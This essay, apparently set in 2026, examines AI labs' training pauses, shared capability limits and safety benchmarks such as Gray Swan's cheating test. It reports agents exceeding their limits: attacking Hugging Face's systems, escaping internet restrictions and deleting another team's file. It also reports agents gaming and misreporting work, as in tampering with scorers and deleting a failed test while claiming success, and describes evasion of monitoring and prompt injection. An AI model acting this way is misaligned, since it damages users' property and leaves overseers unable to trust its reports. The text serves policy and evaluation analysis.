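A lab builds a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training process rewards good results. The lab then tests the model, lets its own staff use it, and sells it. The lab can pause at any of these points.

The first pauses followed security failures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August.

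Anthropic had similar problems. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that after three incidents, Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams temporarily stopped developing new features.

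OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also disclosed that Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced ones, because its filters against misuse weren't good enough.

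| Lab | What it stopped | Would customers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks in August | Not directly |
| OpenAI | The launch of its Astra model, postponed to strengthen safeguards | Yes, if they were waiting for it |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Not directly |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks in summer | Not directly |
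| Anthropic | Work on new product features, while engineers improved security | Possibly |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, until its misuse filters improve | Yes |
| Anthropic | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff, during further testing | No |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January at the earliest | Only if the model arrives late |
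| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for 14 days after training | No |

Some coverage confused two of Anthropic's decisions. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens as if the company were holding back a finished model for six weeks. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hadn't begun to pretrain. The separate pause in general release has no fixed length because it depends on the filters.

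Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pretraining delay doesn't affect the models already on sale. It would affect customers only if the next generation reached them late, and even then they might not know it was late, because nobody has announced a launch date.

### The race to the bottom and the "Race to the Top"

Amodei's September essay warns of a race to the bottom, in which commercial incentives can make competing labs careless. His answer, set out more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is a "Race to the Top", in which one lab adopts a responsible practice, shows that a company can afford it, and so pressures the others to do the same.

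The pressure Amodei describes comes mainly from hiring. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers or the media but doesn't develop the point, so his theory depends much less on buyers rewarding safety than the phrase "market-like forces" suggests.

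Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months. This may be one example, though nobody knows how well the model would have sold in that time.

Amodei acknowledges a difficulty with the strategy. A leading lab has more influence over the others, but by staying in the lead it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy the speed as well as the good practices, and that Anthropic's practices aren't nearly good enough to make up for the added speed. He also notes that Amodei admits a lab can set an example from second place. The disagreement depends on how much influence a lab would lose by falling slightly behind, which nobody has measured.

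Rivals responded to the September essay, at least in words. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman publicly backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing didn't mean stopping.

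Hirshleifer and Teoh distinguish herding from clustering, in which people respond to the same event rather than to one another. The pauses look more like clustering than herding towards caution, because OpenAI had already paused some training in August, weeks before Amodei's essay, and both labs were reacting to failures of their own. A lab that paused because a rival had, without an incident of its own, would be better evidence of a race to the top.

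### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Both labs' safety policies also take competitors' actions into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has let the company adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly.

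A lab has a reasonable case for relaxing its safeguards if criminals can already get dangerous help from another lab's model, because strict filters may then protect nobody and may push honest users towards the less careful lab. But the least careful lab could then start to set the standard for everyone. If one lab relaxes its safeguards and a second follows, a third may take their agreement as evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary, even though only the first lab examined the question. That would be an information cascade among labs instead of buyers. OpenAI's promise to check the risk for itself protects against this, provided that the check is thorough enough to outweigh the other labs' example.

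Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The pauses later that year were therefore voluntary, and Anthropic could end them at any time. Mills and Sabin note that Anthropic had earlier argued there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. It then paused some work anyway, without a commitment to do so. But a rival deciding whether to slow down has less reason to rely on a pause that Anthropic hasn't promised to keep.

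In the race models described earlier, a firm may want to stop only if it expects its rivals to stop too. Labs could solve this problem by agreeing on when to pause, as *Coordinated Pausing* proposed. Under that scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work, and other labs would hear of the failure and pause their own related work. All of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In 2026, labs learned of incidents through blog posts and the press, and each decided for itself whether another lab's incident concerned it. Amodei urged every lab to behave as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

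He also warned that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is the most likely obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals to agree on holding back products. His three-step plan therefore starts with a step a lab can take alone, giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is an arrangement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would also make the later steps credible, because labs could use them to verify that a rival had slowed down.

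### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI wants labs to hold back at the same points. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a lab which holds back alone can lose ground to the others. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. At each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going on. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

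Shared limits on AI models require a common measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that a week earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of a text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

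The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its models' loss on a private collection of the company's own code, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from about 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposes that labs not cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to monitor AI behaviour.

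Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his examples, which set the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

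| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had agreed that no model should go below a loss of 0.89 without better safeguards, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the limit and o3 would not have, although o3 was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140, despite having almost the same loss.

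Kaplan also objects that a lab can change the number without changing much else, by altering its mix of training data or the format of the test. Finally, he argues that a limit on pretraining would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

These are strong arguments against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. A limit on loss also has an advantage over the most obvious alternative, a limit on computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who prefers loss because labs keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. Anthropic plans to track several things, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

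Checking compliance looks harder. Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, according to Kaplan. A lab can see how fast a rival is improving but not how far ahead the rival is. Pachocki had hesitated to publish because competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands. The theory gives this worry some support, since labs that discover a close rival may cut corners. A common test would make a limit enforceable, but it would also show every lab how close the others were. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays proposes outside checks, whereas Kaplan's post does.

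Amodei would instead let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. CyberScoop reports that he prefers this to a limit on computing power for AI research because it encourages companies to build safer technology. A lab that solved the safety problem first could train or release its model first, so competition would reward caution. This works only if evaluators can tell good safeguards from bad ones, because otherwise labs would compete to look safe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that prefers limits on computing power, thinks the science of risk assessment is still too weak to avoid disputed judgements.

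### Six weeks or three days

The AI Futures Project also modeled how long the pauses would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay is two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's researchers can continue their other research and improve their methods while they wait. The model that starts training in January may therefore be better than the one that would have started in November. Anthropic will lose some time, but much less than six weeks.

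The 14-day wait attracted less attention but could matter more. Amodei presents it as a small step towards a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. It applies to every model that advances the frontier, so its effects accumulate:

| Measure | Delay before AI matches the best human AI researchers | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
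| 14-day wait after each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

All these figures are medians from a forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The first row also assumes that the wait, which Anthropic has called an experiment, stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

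Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about the purpose of a slowdown. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

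Other critics doubted Anthropic's sincerity. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral pauses. After the delay became public, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now spend the same computing power on later stages, as it might have done anyway.

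Outsiders can't easily rule that out. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a sham, and a third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed to losses that would be hard to fake. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Dearnaley added that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic that autumn. OpenAI's two known training pauses add up to less than four weeks, and they stopped different kinds of work, so the comparison is rough. But if a rival has also slowed down, Anthropic gives up less of its lead by waiting.

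Dearnaley also defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If its leaders think AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic gets there first, but a 60 percent chance when someone else does, stopping alone would make the world less safe. The argument is valid, but every lab can make it about itself, and the racing models predict disaster when they all do. It also assumes that rivals would carry on at the same speed. If Anthropic's stopping persuaded others to slow down too, the 60 percent might be too low.

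### Fear of losing customers, and other fears

OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost". That could mean lost customers, lost research time, or both. Herding among buyers can make the loss of customers much worse, but has little direct effect on how fast a lab's research goes.

The available figures show no loss of customers from OpenAI's pauses. In Ramp's records, the shares of businesses paying OpenAI and Anthropic each rose by about one percentage point between August and October, though the records don't show how companies divide their work between labs. Customers had little to react to, since the products they used stayed on sale.

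Nobody can yet say how customers responded to Anthropic's announcement, because it came on the last day of November and no full month of usage data exists. The next Claude release will be a more interesting test. If it arrives six weeks late, some buyers may have moved to a rival by then, and six weeks is about as long as a leading model now stays in first place. As in the earlier example of delay, the harm to Anthropic would depend mainly on how long those buyers stayed away, although it could still make up some of the lost time in later stages of training.

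Other labs kept launching models that autumn. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google launched it before Amodei announced the delay, so it can't have been a response. The ranking suggests why Anthropic could wait. A lab whose current model is still near the top risks losing fewer customers by delaying its next one than a lab that has already fallen behind.

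A pause might attract cautious buyers, but it is an ambiguous signal. OpenAI paused in September because it had caught an agent getting past its restrictions. A customer could conclude either that OpenAI's models are dangerous or that its monitoring works. A lab with poor monitoring might find nothing and never pause, so buyers who avoided every lab that reported an incident would sometimes favour a more careless lab.

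Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the delay was announced. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had completed an $81 billion share offering, the largest on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise counts against the view that shareholders always want speed, but one morning's price is weak evidence. Investors may have been buying because of rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in code-breaking. They may also have read the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be.

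Staff may have more influence than either group. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Losing such people hurts a lab's research and reputation, so in this case competition can favour caution. Amodei's account of hiring relies on the same pressure.

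Mowshowitz worries that the hiring pressure could be based on a false signal. A candidate who wants to work at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to show that she would fit in, and then give the same reason to the company she turns down. That company then overestimates how much recruits care about safety. He calls this a possible "social preference cascade" but thinks the effects are usually good. The company will probably invest more in safety, at least until it notices that people accept its offers anyway.

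Amodei's own argument best fits the fear of losing a research lead. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If AI is also speeding up AI research, a small lead may grow, because the lab with the better model can use it to build the next one. The 14-day wait gives up some of that advantage, although no customer would notice the wait. Even if every buyer tested models independently and waited for the safest one, a lab would still have this reason to avoid waiting alone.

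## Safety rankings and reputation as signals buyers could follow

Buyers can reward a safer model only if they can tell which one it is, which their own tests seldom show. Herding might help, because a company that knows almost nothing about the safety of two models has little reason to go against a public ranking. Even a moderately accurate ranking could therefore send many buyers to careful labs, though it could just as easily send them to labs that are good at passing the test.

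### Gray Swan's cheating test

On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of leading models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks covering hazards such as help with biological weapons and manipulation of users. The benchmark that matters most to companies using agents measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without achieving the task's purpose.

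*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests of whether AI agents cheat. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

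A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
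| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which almost reaches the best Gemini 4 model at one end and GPT-6.2 Astra at the other. But a margin of that size could not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

The average can also hide whether a model cheats in one kind of work or in all of them, which is what a buyer most needs to know. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs in each scenario. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for that kind of work, but it would have to check everything the second model did. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a careful buyer can tell these models apart,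 but a buyer who only copies the ranking won't.

The ranking of models also depends on the hazard. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that each model gives way to at least one of 15 different attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3 percent, with the Claude models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 percent, which would mean about a 17 percent chance per attack if all 15 were independent and equally likely to work. A company whose agents read a lot of email from strangers might therefore reasonably prefer a Gemini model, even though it cheats more often than GPT-6.2 Astra.

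Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported its 2025 contest to break AI agents, The Decoder reported. OpenAI announced in 2024 that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, had joined its board. None of this shows that the scores are biased, and OpenAI did not come first on prompt injection. Still, a ranking that influenced a lot of spending would need to be more independent of the companies it ranks.

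### How much depends on the test

Other researchers have measured cheating and got quite different results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of a hacking exercise or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor read each agent's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor can miss cheating, AISI treats its rates as lower limits.

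All five models the institute reported on in July 2026 tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, says GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 attempts, or 14.1 percent, while Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 percent. All three OpenAI models had higher rates than the two Anthropic models, the reverse of the order at the top of Gray Swan's list. The two results are compatible because the institute tested older models on a different kind of work. But a company that chose a lab by its cheating rate would have chosen Anthropic in July and OpenAI in December.

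How much a model cheats also depends on the wording of its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent with the ordinary instructions to 8.5 percent with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to. Agents also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the system that ran the test. A buyer who writes strict instructions may therefore get much less cheating than a ranking suggests, or occasionally more.

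In the same experiment, models given the ordinary instructions passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. On a leaderboard that doesn't check for cheating, a lab that trained its model to stop would fall in the ranking, and buyers who followed it would move towards models that cheat. Counting dishonest passes as failures would remove that penalty and help even buyers who care only about capability.

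Cheating is hard to detect, however. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both can be unreliable. A low cheating score may therefore mean that a model cheats rarely or that it hides cheating well, and buyers who favored low scores would reward both kinds of model. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one, but an agent may also find loopholes that nobody planted, which this method doesn't cover.

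Models may also behave better when they notice that someone is testing them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this as a concern for fixed tests and describes where each of its methods falls short, including monitoring during real use. Evidence from ordinary work avoids this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2 percent of sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

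Those sessions don't give a fair ranking, because developers choose which model gets which job. A model that people trust with difficult work has more opportunities to fail. The same problem arises for Arena's Alignment Index, which also draws on real sessions.

Another worry, after what happened with Chatbot Arena, is that labs might game the benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This helps, but a lab that serves a model through its own interface can in principle see the prompts that testers send. A lab could also buy private tests of several versions and release the one that scored best. As with the Arena's variants, part of that score would be luck, which can make a good deal of difference on a benchmark with only 25 scenarios.

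### Grading the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, grades companies rather than models in its AI Safety Index. No company got better than a C+ in either 2025 edition.

A grade for a whole lab can cover things that no test of a finished model can measure, such as whether the lab has a credible plan for an emergency. It also lasts longer than a model does. When a leading model keeps first place for about six weeks, a buyer with a slow approval process may no longer want the model it checked.

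A company's grade is a poor guide to the safety of any particular product. On Gray Swan's cheating test, Google's models ranged from 8.0 percent, one of the better results, to 62.8 percent, the worst. Anthropic's ranged from 4.1 to at least 14.1 percent. Graders also have to judge policies partly by what companies disclose, so a lab that writes good documents may get a higher grade than a careful lab that publishes little.

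Grades and test scores create different incentives. A lab can improve its cheating score by changing how it trains the next model, which may take weeks. It might have to give outsiders some power over its decisions to improve its governance grade. If buyers look only at model scores, labs have a commercial reason to improve those scores but not their governance, even though governance may matter more when a lab has to decide whether to pause.

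### What labs choose to advertise

Labs could publicise safety scores themselves, but they almost never do. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark that 11 model developers mentioned in their main announcements of 139 releases in 2025. None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety, including resistance to prompt injection and how a model portrays race and gender.

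The researchers left out model cards, where labs normally report safety results. Their finding therefore shows that labs did not use safety results to sell their models, though they may still have run the tests. Labs know their customers well and advertise almost anything else they do well at, which suggests that they didn't expect a good safety score to win business. They may also have feared that even a low number for dangerous behaviour would put customers off. Agents' failures have had much more publicity since then, so the announcements of 2026 may look different.

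The selection of benchmarks changes quickly and differs between developers. Of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements, 28 percent came out that year and 32 percent the year before. Nearly two-thirds appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent appeared for only one model. Even the most popular, a set of problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

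This makes it hard for buyers to compare models and lets labs choose tests on which their models do well. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own results. They also describe the same test in different ways. Only 53.7 percent of announcements presented LiveCodeBench as a test of coding, which is what its creators designed it to be. If safety scores became good advertising, each lab would presumably choose the hazard on which its model looked best. OpenAI could already use the Gray Swan results to advertise honesty, and Google could use them to advertise resistance to attackers.

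Mistakes in a benchmark don't seem to stop labs from using it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, had answers that published research directly contradicted. Baack and colleagues found that over 60 percent of the announcements mentioning the test came after that review. The test had been available since January, so about half of the announcements would have come after the review if developers had used the test at a steady rate. A lab has a good reason to keep using a flawed test because it can compare its scores with its rivals'. This is a network benefit rather than a cascade. A flawed safety ranking could last for the same reason.

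### Why attention gathers on a few tests

Buyers can follow a safety signal together only if they look at the same one. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, suggest that this may happen without anyone arranging it. They studied 134 public benchmarks, some of which test safety, and gave each a weight based on its academic citations (c) and the number of people who had starred its code on the site GitHub (s):

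weight = log(1 + c) + 0.25 × log(1 + s)

They then divided each benchmark's weight among its authors' institutions. The logarithms shrink large differences, so a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 1,000 stars gets only about one and a half times the weight of one with 100 of each. Influence was still extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89, and three countries produced 83 percent of the benchmarks. These figures are rough because the researchers used an AI model to infer where authors worked and didn't merge different names for the same institution.

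This is compatible with the fragmentation in labs' announcements, because a few tests attract most of the attention while many others appear only once. A new safety ranking could easily become one of the tests that appear only once. Gray Swan has the advantage of testing many models in the same way soon after release, which no lab's own announcement does.

Cebrian and colleagues also found, in a simulation, that a faster supply of new benchmarks spread influence more widely, though a sudden flood of them could make it harder for people to agree on a common standard. Stronger penalties for over-fitting (tuning a model to a test until the score no longer reflects general ability) had little effect on how widely influence spread. So if labs learned to game a dominant safety ranking, punishing them might not be enough to move attention to a better one.

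Concentration would also give one small organisation a lot of influence over labs' priorities, which could be good for safety.

### Do buyers respond?

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, Amodei's phrase for labs copying one another's good practices. According to InternetUA, the tracker is also meant to help companies judge the risks of deploying a particular model. It is far too new to have affected any published sales or usage figures, so the argument that buyers will respond has to rely on older and less direct evidence.

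The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that most of Ramp's business customers pay. This looks encouraging, but both labs also make the most capable models, so buyers who never thought about safety would have chosen the same two. Both also have more money than most rivals to spend on training out bad behaviour. Customers on Vercel's gateway had moved most of their tokens to open-weight models by August, and the open-weight models that Gray Swan tested did badly on both cheating and prompt injection. But those customers had no public cheating scores to consult, so the shift is weak evidence of how they would have used such scores.

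A fall in cheating also doesn't prove that customers demanded it. Anthropic's rate dropped from 14.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5 before Gray Swan launched the tracker. Customers may have complained about agents that cheated, but Anthropic had its own reasons to act. Its researchers reported in August that models that learn to cheat in training can later misbehave more seriously. Any further improvement in 2027 will be hard to credit to the tracker because rates were already falling.

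Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026, over limits on how the military could use Claude, is the closest thing to a test of whether a principled reputation wins customers. In Ramp's records, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by about 11 percentage points between January and March, to 30.6 percent, growing about twice as fast per month as it had between December and January. OpenAI's share fell by less than one point in the same two months. If the dispute influenced businesses at all, it mostly led them to add Claude rather than drop ChatGPT.

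Claude Code was spreading quickly at the time, which could explain the whole increase. Ramp's records also leave out individual consumers, who can switch chatbots quickly and may care more about a company's politics than a finance department does. Comparing firms that had already adopted Claude Code with firms that had no use for it would be more informative, but Ramp's published totals don't allow this.

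Even a large response from customers would have been to Anthropic's public stand, not to a safer model. Customers can learn something about the company's principles from its refusal of certain military uses, but the refusal doesn't make Claude less likely to delete another team's files. In February, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so a buyer who took the dispute as proof of general caution would have been rewarding a lab that had just loosened one of its own safety rules. Customers who reward public stands give labs a reason to take them, which may be worth having, but a lab can take a popular stand without testing its models any longer than before.

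A choice experiment would show how much companies value safety better than a survey would, because any company can say it values safety without giving anything up. Researchers could offer real buyers pairs of models whose price, capability and safety score vary at random, then work out how much more buyers will pay, and how much capability they will give up, for a higher safety score. A gateway could run a similar test by showing cheating scores to half of its customers and comparing which models the two halves choose.

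### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

In Tsoy's model, client firms pay for safety because they bear the cost of accidents. By the same reasoning, buyers will probably care about the Gray Swan scores that measure failures they would have to pay for. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a month, and each case of cheating costs $20 to find and repair. (Both numbers are invented.) A model that cheats 0.8 percent of the time causes 80 such cases, and one that cheats 8 percent of the time causes 800. The first model saves the company $14,400 a month, so if the company trusts the scores, it should be willing to pay up to $1.44 more per task for that model, even if it cares only about its own costs.

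Buyers have less reason to care about safeguards against biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 2.9 percent of attempts and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2 percent, but a travel agency loses nothing from the difference, because the victims of an attack would be strangers. Stricter filters may even hurt the agency if they block harmless requests, as Fable 5's did. Even a perfectly accurate and well-known ranking of these safeguards might therefore leave sales unchanged. Herding doesn't solve this, because it can only spread a preference that some early buyers already had.

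Liability could make labs or their customers pay for harm to outsiders. Insurers would then have a reason to study safety scores and charge more to cover riskier models, so even buyers who never looked at a ranking would see the difference in their premiums. This works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough for someone to pay. A lab that caused a catastrophe could go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone.

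Rare disasters are also the hardest risk to score. A model that doesn't cheat in 125 test runs could still have a true cheating rate as high as about 2.4 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a disaster happens in fewer than one session in a million, a tester would need about three million sessions without one. A lab's reputation is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a careless lab has a 10 percent chance of a disaster each year and a careful lab a 1 percent chance, and a buyer can't tell which is which. If one of them goes a year without a disaster, the probability that it is the careful one rises from 50 percent to only about 52 percent.

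Minor misconduct could serve as a warning of worse behaviour, because it is frequent enough to measure. Anthropic's finding that cheating in training can lead to worse behaviour supports this, as does the July attack on Hugging Face, which began with OpenAI's agents looking for ways to cheat on a test. But the link could weaken once labs compete on the score, because a lab might train away the minor offences that testers count without fixing the cause. AISI's results also give buyers a reason not to rely on a stable rate of cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow even if models cheat no more often, since more capable models may do more damage and be harder to catch.

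Auditors can look for causes as well as symptoms if they have enough time and access. After the July attack, investigators had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. No customer could have done even this limited review. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that labs, researchers and governments need minimum standards, with rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". Such rules would protect people who never buy a model, and would apply to a lab whether or not its customers had noticed anything wrong.
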